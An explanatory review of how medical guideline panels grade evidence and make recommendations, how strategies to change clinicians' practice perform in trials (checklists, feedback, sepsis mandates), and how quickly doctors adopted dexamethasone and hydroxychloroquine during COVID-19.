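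For pneumonia, a panel would weigh the 29 deaths prevented against harms such as high blood sugar. Corticosteroids are cheap, and nearly all patients care more about surviving than about a temporary rise in blood sugar, so a strong recommendation is plausible whether the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. The severity of the illness probably matters more than that difference in certainty, because if the drugs cut the risk of death by the same proportion in everyone, patients who were unlikely to die gain very little. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2024 guideline strongly recommends corticosteroids for severe bacterial pneumonia, based on moderate-certainty evidence, and makes no recommendation for less severe cases.

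### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Sometimes waiting for better evidence would be unwise. GRADE's developers identify five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation on evidence of low or very low certainty. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for the guideline-writing software MAGICapp, gives an example of each.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
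|---|---|---|
| The illness is life-threatening and the treatment might save lives | For the treatment | Oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, for bird flu |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for scarring of the lungs |
| Two options seem equally effective, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy or surgery for a stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria |
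| Two options are known to be equally effective, and one may be riskier | Against the riskier option | Newer anti-clotting pills during pregnancy |
| The treatment might cause catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

The evidence on oseltamivir came from seasonal flu, so it was indirect and gave only low certainty for bird flu. WHO still strongly recommended the drug for bird flu, which killed a large share of patients and had no effective alternative treatment. MAGICapp suggests that in all five situations a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

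Most of the exceptions lead a panel to advise against something or to choose the safer option. The life-threatening exception is the easiest to misuse, because it supports giving a treatment that may not work. Heart attacks are life-threatening, so a panel could have used this exception to recommend lidocaine for them, despite the lack of evidence that it helped. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, warn that an unjustified strong recommendation can also hold back the trials that would provide better evidence. Once doctors regard a treatment as standard, they may be unwilling to assign patients at random to go without it.

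### Standards for the panel and its methods

In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, published standards for trustworthy guidelines in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. The standards cover openness about methods and funding, conflicts of interest, panel membership, systematic reviews, ratings for evidence and recommendations, clear wording, outside review and updating. A panel should include patients and experts in research methods as well as clinicians.

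Under the standards, people declare their interests before they join a panel, and members give up investments that the guideline could affect. Declared interests include intellectual ones, since researchers may defend a treatment because they built a career on it. Panels can seldom exclude everyone with a conflict because the people who know a treatment best have often run its trials, as Jernberg had with beta-blockers. Declaring a conflict does not stop a member from steering the panel, so members with conflicts should be a minority and the chair should have no conflicts. Funders should have no role in writing the guideline.

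Researchers often judge finished guidelines with AGREE II, a checklist of 23 items in six areas: scope and purpose, involvement of the people affected, rigour of development, clarity, applicability, and editorial independence, which covers the funder's influence and panel members' competing interests. Raters score each item from 1 to 7. A high score means the panel followed and described good methods, but its advice could still be wrong.

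*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) scored 76 American and European heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024 on the eight items for rigour. The average was 29 out of 56, with 36 for the American guidelines and 24 for the European ones, and scores did not clearly improve over the 12 years. Of the 47 European guidelines, 45 did not report a systematic literature search. The item with the lowest average score was having a procedure for updates. Living guidelines, in which panels revise individual recommendations as evidence arrives, are one attempt to keep guidelines up to date.

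### How much heart advice rests on the best evidence

The main American and European heart societies use their own grades instead of GRADE. Level A usually means evidence from several randomised trials or a meta-analysis. Level B covers a single trial or observational studies, and level C is mostly expert opinion. In 2009, Tricoci, Allen and colleagues counted the grades in guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (*Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines*). Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues repeated the count ten years later, and Physician's Weekly reported their results.

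| Audit | Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricoci and colleagues | 16 American, current in 2008 | 2,711 | 11.6% | 46.0% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues | 26 American, current at the 2019 audit | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| Gomes and colleagues | 76 American and European, 2013–2024 | 10,923 | 14.1% | 46.0% |

Cardiology has more large trials than most of medicine, so these shares are surprisingly low. Recommendations in the highest class were only somewhat better supported. Tricoci and colleagues found that 245 of those 1,305 recommendations rested on level A evidence. The guideline on heart valve disease had one level A recommendation out of 320.

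Most heart care could still be backed by good evidence even though the shares of level A recommendations are low, because a recommendation that applies to millions of patients counts the same as one that applies to a few hundred. Panels have also written more recommendations over time. In the guidelines that Tricoci and colleagues could compare with a first version, the total rose by 48%. A panel that adds advice on rare problems lowers its share of level A recommendations without weakening any of its earlier advice.

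Some questions are also very hard to test in trials. *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines* reports that only one of 208 recommendations in the European guideline on heart disease and pregnancy had level A evidence, and 89.4% had level C. In such cases, a panel can either say nothing or give its best opinion and label it as opinion. The US Preventive Services Task Force avoids recommendations without supporting evidence. The argument for offering an opinion, as the heart societies do, is that doctors still have to treat the patient and may need advice most when trials are lacking.

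### How often panels overstate their case

Expert opinion does more damage when a panel presents it as a firm instruction. Yao and colleagues examined recommendations that the American heart societies and the American Society of Clinical Oncology had labelled as based on low-quality evidence. They counted how many were strong, and how many of the strong ones fit none of GRADE's five exceptions. They also cited earlier studies of WHO, the Endocrine Society and UpToDate, an online reference for doctors.

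| Guideline body | Recommendations on low-quality evidence | Strong | Strong, with no exception to justify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| American heart societies | 504 | 232 (46%) | 206 (41%) |
| American Society of Clinical Oncology | 404 | 122 (30%) | 82 (20%) |
| WHO | 302 | 160 (53%) | 73 (24%) |
| Endocrine Society | 256 | 121 (47%) | 33 (13%) |
| UpToDate | 4,335 | 366 (8%) | 145 (3%) |

The 41% is a share of the heart societies' recommendations based on low-quality evidence, and equals about 14% of all 1,434 recommendations. Panels made strong recommendations without justification more often when they relied on expert consensus. In the heart guidelines, 56% of the consensus recommendations based on low-quality evidence were strong without justification, compared with 31% of those the societies called evidence-based.

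Yao and colleagues call the unjustified recommendations "probably harmful", but they did not measure harm to patients. Guyatt is one of the co-authors, and they judged the two American bodies by the rules of a system that neither body uses. They may also have counted some common-sense advice as a failure. One of their examples of an inappropriate recommendation is that doctors should calculate a patient's risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. GRADE has a separate category, the good practice statement, for advice that hardly needs a trial, but they did not check how many recommendations belonged there.

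Still, 206 is a large number, and the rules are not unique to GRADE. A panel that calls the evidence weak but tells doctors to act without hesitation should explain why.

Panels that adopt GRADE do not always give a reason for making a strong recommendation from low certainty evidence. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined eight Irish national guidelines that used the system. Of 151 strong recommendations, 96 rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies, and none of the guidelines cited one of GRADE's five exceptions. Chong and colleagues then tried to supply the missing reasons for the 78 that had some evidence. They could fit 55 to an exception, usually the one for life-threatening situations, which makes sense because half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies. Most of the rest were about procedure, such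 as which organisation should be responsible for a task. The panels may often have had good reasons, but readers had to guess what they were.

### Do raters agree?

Two people can apply the same rules and reach different ratings. Guyatt and colleagues report that studies have found low agreement between reviewers who use RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging bias in trials. Review teams also differ in how many serious flaws a study must have before they rate it as high-risk. One team required one, another two, and a third three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, but they doubt that anyone will ever settle the matter, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias.

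Agreement was better in Yao's study, where two reviewers independently decided whether each strong recommendation fitted an exception. Their agreement was 0.74 for the heart guidelines and 0.81 for the cancer ones, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the reviewers belonged to one team and were answering a narrow question. An overall GRADE rating combines judgements on five possible weaknesses, and separate panels could differ on any of them.

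### Objections to ranking evidence

Some critics reject ranking evidence by study design. *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur, 2018) cites Borgerson's argument that randomised trials have no special access to causes and are not necessarily less biased than other studies. Borgerson also observes that other sciences seldom use such rankings.

Mercuri and colleagues' own criticism is mostly about how GRADE adds and subtracts levels. GRADE lowers a rating by one level for poor blinding and by one level for probable reporting bias, though nobody has shown that the two weaken evidence equally. The levels only rank the evidence, so the drop from high to moderate may be larger or smaller than the drop from moderate to low. A trial with very serious flaws can also get the same rating as a good observational study and a higher one than a well-understood biological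 mechanism.

They also argue that confidence depends on what people already know. A doctor who understands how a drug works and has used similar drugs for years could reasonably be convinced by one good observational study, even though GRADE would normally rate that evidence low. The same doctor could reasonably doubt a single large trial of a treatment with no known mechanism, even though GRADE could rate the trial's evidence high.

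GRADE's defenders concede some of this. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* accepts that dividing a continuum into four levels is partly arbitrary, but argues that simplicity and transparency justify this. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt and colleagues justify the cut-offs for large effects with modelling studies suggesting that hidden differences between groups are unlikely to double a risk and very unlikely to multiply it by five.

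They also describe cases where the usual ranking does not apply. A study of 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy gave reliable rates of bleeding and perforation without a comparison group, because these events hardly ever happen to people who have not had the procedure. It also does not take a trial to know that adrenaline works for a severe allergic reaction.

Under GRADE, a panel can make a conditional recommendation at any level of certainty in the evidence. Mercuri and colleagues misread GRADE in one of their objections, where they ask which level is good enough for a recommendation and suggest that a low rating would rule one out. They also quote the 2004 definitions of the levels, which were about whether further research would change the estimate. The newer definitions are about how far the truth may lie from the estimate, and Core GRADE adds a stated threshold, so the levels are less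 vague than they were.

Neither the modelling nor the appeal to simplicity answers the complaint about equal steps. GRADE is therefore easier to defend as a way of making panels show their reasoning than as a way of measuring certainty. If a panel publishes its threshold of 10 deaths per 1,000, for example, a reader who would set it at 5 can work out what would change.

The system also depends on what the panel notices. A panel would have given the early beta-blocker trials, taken together, a high rating when they came out. After the rest of heart attack care changed, they became only indirect evidence about new patients. A panel that missed this could have kept rating them high.

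## Controlled trials and field studies: what changes clinicians' practice

Even a sound guideline can change very little. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) gathered 120 surveys of doctors and sorted the barriers to following a guideline into seven kinds. The table gives the share of doctors who reported each kind.

| Barrier | Surveys | Lowest and highest share | Median share |
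|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing that the guideline exists | 46 | 1% to 84% | 54.5% |
| Not knowing what it recommends | 31 | 0% to 89% | 56.5% |
| Disagreeing with it | 33 | 1% to 91% | Not given |
| Doubting one's ability to carry it out | 19 | 1% to 65% | 13% |
| Doubting that it will help patients | 8 | 8% to 90% | 26% |
| Habit | 14 | 23% to 66% | 42% |
| External barriers, such as lack of time or money | 34 | Not given | Not given |

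The surveys covered different guidelines and different doctors, so these figures cannot show which barrier matters most. Seventy of the 120 surveys also covered only one kind of barrier. A survey limited to whether doctors have heard of a guideline, for example, would not reveal that a clinic is short of nurses.

How to get doctors to follow a guideline depends on what is stopping them. Mailing it out again may help those who missed it the first time, but it does nothing for those who lack the time or equipment to follow it. Cabana and colleagues therefore suggest identifying the cause before choosing a remedy.

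### Barriers in one hospital

Many barriers to changing practice lie in the organisation rather than in the individual doctor. The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research is a widely used list of things that help or hinder such a change. *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) groups them into five domains.

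Van Zyl, van Wyk and Leech (2023), in *The use of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, applied the framework to a hospital where surgical teams did not cooperate well enough to use WHO's checklist properly. They interviewed nine surgeons and six operating theatre nurses. In a hospital like this one, the five domains would raise the following questions:

- **Innovation** is the thing that the hospital wants to introduce, here the checklist. Do staff believe the evidence for it, and can they adapt it to their own operations?
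- **Outer setting** is the world around the hospital. Does the government require the checklist, and do other hospitals use it?
- **Inner setting** is the hospital itself. Are there enough staff to stop and go through the list, and can a nurse safely interrupt a surgeon?
- **Individuals** are the people involved and their roles. Does a respected surgeon support the checklist or make jokes about it?
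- **Implementation process** is what the hospital does to bring the change about. Did anyone train the teams, watch them use the list and fix what went wrong?

The framework helps a hospital look for problems in places it might have missed. It does not show which problem is most serious or how to solve it. Wilson and Kislov warn that a list of barriers is not enough for choosing an implementation strategy (a deliberate method for changing practice).

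### How researchers test a strategy

The fairest test of a strategy is usually a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign whole clinics or hospitals to the strategy or to a comparison group. If they assigned individual doctors, a doctor who received new training might pass it on to a colleague in the comparison group, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

When a trial randomises by clinic, each additional patient at a clinic adds less information, because patients at the same clinic tend to get similar care. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinic and the ICC (intra-cluster correlation coefficient) measures how similar care is within a clinic. An ICC of 0 means care is no more similar within a clinic than between clinics, and 1 means care within a clinic is identical.

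Suppose a trial has 20 clinics with 50 patients each, and the ICC is 0.05. The divisor is 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide as much information as about 290 unrelated ones. Doubling the number of patients at each clinic raises the equivalent number to only 336, while doubling the number of clinics raises it to 580. Good trials of this kind therefore need many sites, which makes them expensive.

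### How much the common strategies achieve

Researchers have tested audit and feedback more than almost any other strategy. Someone measures how often clinicians do what a guideline recommends (the audit) and shows them the results (the feedback). The latest version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, dated 2026, includes 292 randomised trials.

Reminders prompt a clinician about a particular patient. Cochrane's *The effect of manually-generated reminders delivered to providers on paper* covers notes that staff prepare without a computer. Cochrane's *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health* covers messages that appear while the clinician is working. In educational outreach, a trained visitor talks to clinicians at their workplace. *Educational outreach visits* (2007) reviews 69 trials of such visits.

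The table shows how many more patients per hundred received the recommended care. The last column gives the range for the middle half of the results.

| Strategy | Studies | Evidence up to | Median gain (percentage points) | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | 292 | June 2020 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 |
| Handwritten or other manual reminders | 63 | December 2018 | 8.5 | 2.5 to 20.6 |
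| On-screen reminders | 28 | July 2008 | 4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 |
| Educational outreach | 69 | March 2007 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 |

The four medians are a poor guide to which strategy a hospital should pick, because they come from trials of different tasks in different decades. Paper reminders look best by these medians, but in direct comparisons with other strategies, such as reminders sent to patients, they did worse by a median of 7.9 points, although the evidence was of low certainty.

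For audit and feedback, the reviewers also calculated a mean gain of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), more than twice the median. The mean gives more weight to larger trials, and a few big successes can raise it without moving the median. The median and the spread are probably a better guide to what a hospital can expect. In about a quarter of the results, feedback brought no improvement or made things worse.

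Gains of this size can still matter across a country. Among 10,000 heart attack patients in 1982, a 6.2-percentage-point increase in beta-blocker use would have meant 620 more people taking the drug. If treating 38 people prevented one death, about 16 fewer patients would have died.

Few of these trials show whether patients got better. On-screen reminders lowered patients' systolic blood pressure by a median of only 1 mmHg, and the review of paper reminders left it unclear whether patients benefited.

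### Why the averages are modest and the results vary

Clinics in the comparison group can usually read the same guideline, and many of their patients already get the right care. Feedback improved practice more where performance was poor to begin with. Clinicians may also ignore the help they are offered. A review by Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that clinicians used software that advises them on patient care only about a third of the time.

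Researchers have often picked a strategy without first identifying the barrier. Wilson and Kislov quote Martin Eccles's name for this approach, ISLAGIATT, short for "It seemed like a good idea at the time".

A label such as "feedback" can also cover very different efforts, from one printed letter to a series of conversations with a trusted colleague. Cochrane found larger effects when clinicians saw their own results instead of their team's, compared themselves with top performers, and received a plan for improving. Comparing themselves with the average of all their peers made no clear difference, perhaps because doctors who are already average see little reason to change.

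Trials that repeated feedback found smaller effects than trials that gave it once, which surprised the reviewers. But trials were not randomly assigned to give feedback once or repeatedly, and researchers may have repeated it mainly for the problems that were hardest to fix.

Many successful programmes combine several strategies. In the English PINCER trial, which Wilson and Kislov describe, pharmacists searched general practice records for patients at risk from their medicines, met the staff to discuss these patients and helped correct the errors. This reduced medication errors more than simple computerised feedback, though the trial could not show how much each part contributed.

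Personal support does not always help, however. Wilson and Kislov also describe a trial in nursing care that compared two kinds of on-site support with simply sending out recommendations on urinary incontinence. Staff followed the recommendations about equally well in all three groups. But researchers who studied individual sites found that the support had worked in some of them, where managers and staff took it up together and it met an existing need.

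### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A widely praised patient safety programme began in Michigan in 2004. It aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006.

Doctors had to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each intensive-care unit. Staff kept the supplies together on a cart and went through a checklist, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The units also received regular feedback on their infection rates.

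Across 103 units, the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

These are very large changes, but the study had no comparison group. The units had volunteered, and they started other safety measures at the same time. Infections were also becoming rarer elsewhere. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that these infections in American intensive-care units fell from 43,000 in 2001 to 18,000 in 2009. Some of that national decline may have come from hospitals copying Michigan.

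England copied the programme in 2009 under the name Matching Michigan. Julian Bion and colleagues published the results in 2013, with data from 215 of the country's 223 intensive-care units. The units joined in four groups at different times, so the researchers could see whether infections fell faster after each group had its training.

In adult units, the rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.5, almost the same as Michigan's final figure. But the rate did not fall any faster after the training, and infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care declined at the same time. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a long-term trend that was already under way. By then, English hospitals had been under national pressure to reduce infections for years.

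If all the English units had started the programme at the same time, it would have appeared to repeat Michigan's success. This makes the Michigan result less convincing, but does not show that the programme failed in Michigan. English units started with about half of Michigan's infection rate, and many had already adopted the recommended practices, so they had less to gain.

A randomised trial by Jill Marsteller and colleagues (2012) gives the Michigan approach some support. It covered 45 American intensive-care units, half of which were assigned to start later. The infection rate fell from 4.5 to 1.3 in the units that started first and from 2.7 to 2.2 in those still waiting. The first group happened to start with a higher rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall without intervention, so the true effect may be smaller than it appears.

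Local commitment could also explain part of the difference between the two countries. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent hundreds of hours observing English units and found that many staff saw Matching Michigan as another government scheme, aimed at a problem they thought they had already dealt with. In Michigan, the hospitals' own association helped run the programme, and doctors and nurses were more likely to treat it as their own.

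The infection figures are less reliable than they look. Bion and colleagues found that English units differed widely in how often they took blood samples to check for infection, and a unit that tests fewer patients will find fewer infections.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The surgical team goes through WHO's 19-item surgical checklist aloud in three parts: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The team confirms, for example, that it has the right patient and that nobody has left a sponge inside the patient.

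Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, New Delhi, London and Manila. They compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 from afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

This study also had no comparison group. Deaths fell by nearly half, while the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety measures the researchers tracked, such as antibiotics on time, rose from 34% to 57%. That increase alone seems too small to explain the drop in deaths. Better teamwork may have helped, but so may other changes at the hospitals.

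Ontario's government then required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, starting in July 2010. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with the three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

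In the Ontario study, the odds of death after checklists were introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. The data are compatible with no benefit, but also with a reduction of up to a fifth, which would save many lives. A reduction of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, is very unlikely.

Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Deaths fell most clearly in the four poorer hospitals.

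Low fidelity is another likely reason. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. But a Toronto team that included Urbach interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, and reported that surgical teams went through the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014, *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*). A requirement to report compliance makes it tempting to record steps that were not done, and AI developers that report on their own safety procedures face the same temptation.

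Results have been better where hospitals put more effort into introducing the checklist. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that included training and support. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in those hospitals between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in 44 others rose from 3.5% to 3.7%. Hospitals that complete a voluntary programme may be better at improving care in general, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

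Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in two Norwegian hospitals by randomizing the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, was not statistically significant. Together, these studies suggest that a checklist can reduce complications when teams actually use it, but that requiring them to use one may achieve little.

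### New York's sepsis rules

Legal mandates can work better than Ontario's did. In 2012, 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after a New York emergency department sent him home. The following year, New York State required all hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating sepsis, train staff and send the state detailed data on their patients. The protocols had to include blood tests and antibiotics within three hours, and further treatment within six hours for the sickest patients.

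Jeremy Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules. They used records of just over a million hospital admissions for sepsis between 2011 and 2015.

| | Deaths before the rules | Deaths after the rules | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26.3% | 22.0% | 4.3 |
| Four other states | 22.0% | 19.1% | 2.9 |

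States without the rules improved two-thirds as much as New York did. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals and for existing trends, Kahn and colleagues estimated that two and a half years after the rules began, New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than it would have been without them (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4).

This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but one state is a small sample. New York began with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. Hospitals that look harder for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

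New York's hospitals had to train staff and submit clinical details that the state could check, while Ontario's mainly reported how often they had used a checklist. This may be why New York's mandate seems to have worked, although the two studies cannot settle the question. A mandate also helps only if the treatment it requires works, and trials later overturned one influential way of treating sepsis.

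### What implementation researchers say about their own field

Thirty years of trials have produced fewer practical answers than researchers had hoped. Wilson and Kislov note that the earliest reviews found "no magic bullets" for improving care, and that newer ones reach much the same conclusion. The 2012 edition of Cochrane's review of audit and feedback included 140 trials and found a median gain of 4.3 points. The latest edition includes more than twice as many trials and found a median gain of 2.7. Care may have been better at the start of the newer trials, but the figures are little evidence that researchers have learned to design much more effective feedback.

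Researchers have written many frameworks for putting research into practice. *Promises and pitfalls in implementation science from the perspective of US-based researchers* (Beidas, Dorsey and colleagues, 2022) puts the number at 150. Wilson and Kislov criticise "me too" frameworks that repeat one another's ideas, and say too little work examines how strategies produce their effects. Without that knowledge, a hospital cannot tell which parts of a programme it can safely drop or change.

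The frameworks can also be hard to use. When Damschroder and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published work with the Consolidated Framework, 58% called it wholly or partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16% thought people outside research would find it easy. Yet many respondents wanted to add something to it, which helps explain how such frameworks grow. The survey would have missed critics who had given up on the framework or never tried it.

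Beidas and colleagues, ten American researchers, imagined that their field had failed and asked why. They feared that it had made little difference to public health, that its strategies were too complex for ordinary clinics, and that its studies took too long. The field set out to shorten the delay between research and practice, but slow studies could create another delay. By the time a study ends, the clinic may have new managers, new priorities or a better treatment to introduce.

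They named safety checklists as one of the few cases where the field had made a broad difference. The Ontario results make even that example uncertain, because the checklist spread widely there without clearly benefiting patients.

Researchers' incentives are part of the problem. Brownson and colleagues point out that universities reward papers and grants, while improvements in health may come long after a project ends. A researcher can therefore have a successful career even if no hospital uses their studies.

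Health systems can work faster when everyone wants the same thing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, quickly worked out five strategies for getting more patients to lie face down, which can ease breathing. Beidas and colleagues also recommend building research into everyday care. A health system could test two kinds of feedback against each other, adopt the better one, and then test the next idea against it.

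## Natural experiments and reversals: when medicine moved fast

COVID-19 put almost every hospital in the same position as Penn Medicine. Staff faced a new disease with no proven treatment, and doctors took up several old, cheap drugs within weeks. That makes the pandemic a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for many people without researchers arranging it. It is more useful for comparing treatments than for studying urgency. Doctors quickly took up both dexamethasone and hydroxychloroquine, which were cheap and familiar, but only dexamethasone saved lives. Researchers cannot use the pandemic to measure how much urgency alone speeds up adoption, because funding, staffing and public attention changed at the same time.

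### Dexamethasone and the RECOVERY trial

In early 2020 doctors disagreed about giving corticosteroids such as dexamethasone to COVID-19 patients. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report that many guidelines advised against these drugs, while Chinese guidance recommended them for severe cases. In some groups of patients, as many as half received them. RECOVERY, a British trial led from the University of Oxford, tested dexamethasone and several other drugs.

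The investigators kept the trial simple enough for overstretched hospitals. Staff at 176 National Health Service organisations entered patients on a website, which randomly assigned them to usual care alone or with a drug. Twice as many patients were assigned to usual care as to dexamethasone. Staff filled in a single follow-up form for each patient, and the researchers took the remaining data from routine health records. Everyone knew who was getting the drug, but this is unlikely to distort a count of deaths within 28 days. The trial recruited 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June, and 6,425 of them were in the dexamethasone comparison.

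| Breathing support at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio, adjusted for age (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

Among patients on ventilators, dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight people treated. Among patients who needed no oxygen, a larger share died with the drug than without it, though that difference could be due to chance. A rule to give dexamethasone to everyone in hospital might have harmed some patients.

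The investigators announced the result in a University of Oxford press release, *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020), eight days after they stopped recruiting. Official advice followed at very different speeds.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Oxford announces the result, and the UK's Chief Medical Officer alerts doctors |
| 22 June | The investigators post a preprint |
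| 25 June | The US treatment guidelines panel recommends dexamethasone |
| July | South Africa's medicines committee recommends it |
| 17 July | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes a preliminary report, and a WHO panel reviews the evidence |
| 2 September | WHO publishes its recommendation |

The British alert told doctors to consider the drug for hospital patients who needed oxygen or ventilation, according to the summary in MHRA's *Letters and drug alerts sent to healthcare professionals in May 2020* (2020). Britain could act within a day partly because it had prepared. Medical Xpress' *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately* (2020) reports that the government had been stockpiling the drug since March and had 200,000 courses ready. Many British hospitals had also taken part in the trial.

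Acting on a press release is risky because outsiders cannot check the analysis. South Africa's committee, NEMLC (2020), sensibly compromised by recommending corticosteroids based on the preprint and committing to a review once a journal had published the trial. The figures in the press release were close to those in the final paper. The rate ratio went from 0.65 to 0.64 for ventilated patients and from 0.80 to 0.82 for patients on oxygen alone.

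Doctors changed their practice within months. *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19* (Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2022) followed patients on oxygen in 237 UK hospitals. The share receiving corticosteroids rose from 27.5% in the week before the announcement to between 75% and 80% by January 2021. The procedures Balas and Boren studied took an estimated 15.6 years to reach half of patients, although corticosteroid use did not start from zero.

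After adjustment for illness severity and other differences, people over 80 still had about half the odds of receiving corticosteroids that people under 50 had. Doctors may have had good reasons in individual cases, but Närhi and colleagues could not rule out unfair access. The rule also became less clear. The first UK guidance covered everyone on oxygen, but in September England's guideline body, NICE, switched to a narrower definition of severe illness. It returned to the simpler rule in April 2021.

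Uptake was less even worldwide. *Implementation of Recommendations on the Use of Corticosteroids in Severe COVID-19* covers 434,851 patients and finds that corticosteroid use rose everywhere, but the rise was clearly linked to RECOVERY and WHO's guidance only in Europe. Most of RECOVERY's patients were European, and the study suggests that doctors elsewhere may have found the evidence less relevant. Differences in supply, or in how many doctors already used the drugs, could also explain the pattern.

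### Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin

Enthusiasm for treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, came well before any good evidence. According to *Expert Credibility and Sentiment in Infodemiology of Hydroxychloroquine's Efficacy*, the idea was circulating in China in January 2020 and reached the United States through social media in early March. That month a French team led by Didier Raoult published encouraging results from 36 patients. Greenfield (2024), in *RFK Jr. has accused the FDA of suppressing hydroxychloroquine*, explains that the researchers had not assigned treatment at random and had dropped six patients whose results would have changed the conclusion.

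Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty*, counted prescriptions dispensed by American pharmacies. New prescriptions for the two drugs rose from 30,476 in February to 222,382 in March. Among specialists who seldom prescribed them, such as eye doctors and anaesthetists, the number rose from 1,143 to 75,569. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs when the US drug regulator, the FDA, authorised emergency use on 28 March. The authorisation covered only hospital patients, so it cannot explain the surge at pharmacies.

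Prescribing also fell quickly. The FDA warned about heart rhythm problems on 24 April, and new prescriptions were down to 37,537 in May. RECOVERY had tested hydroxychloroquine too, and *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* notes that the investigators announced its failure 11 days before announcing their success with dexamethasone. The FDA revoked the authorisation in a letter of 15 June (FDA, 2020). *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* later pooled 13 randomised trials with 18,540 patients. Deaths within 30 days were 1.08 times as frequent on the drug (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.16), and serious side effects were 1.24 times as frequent.

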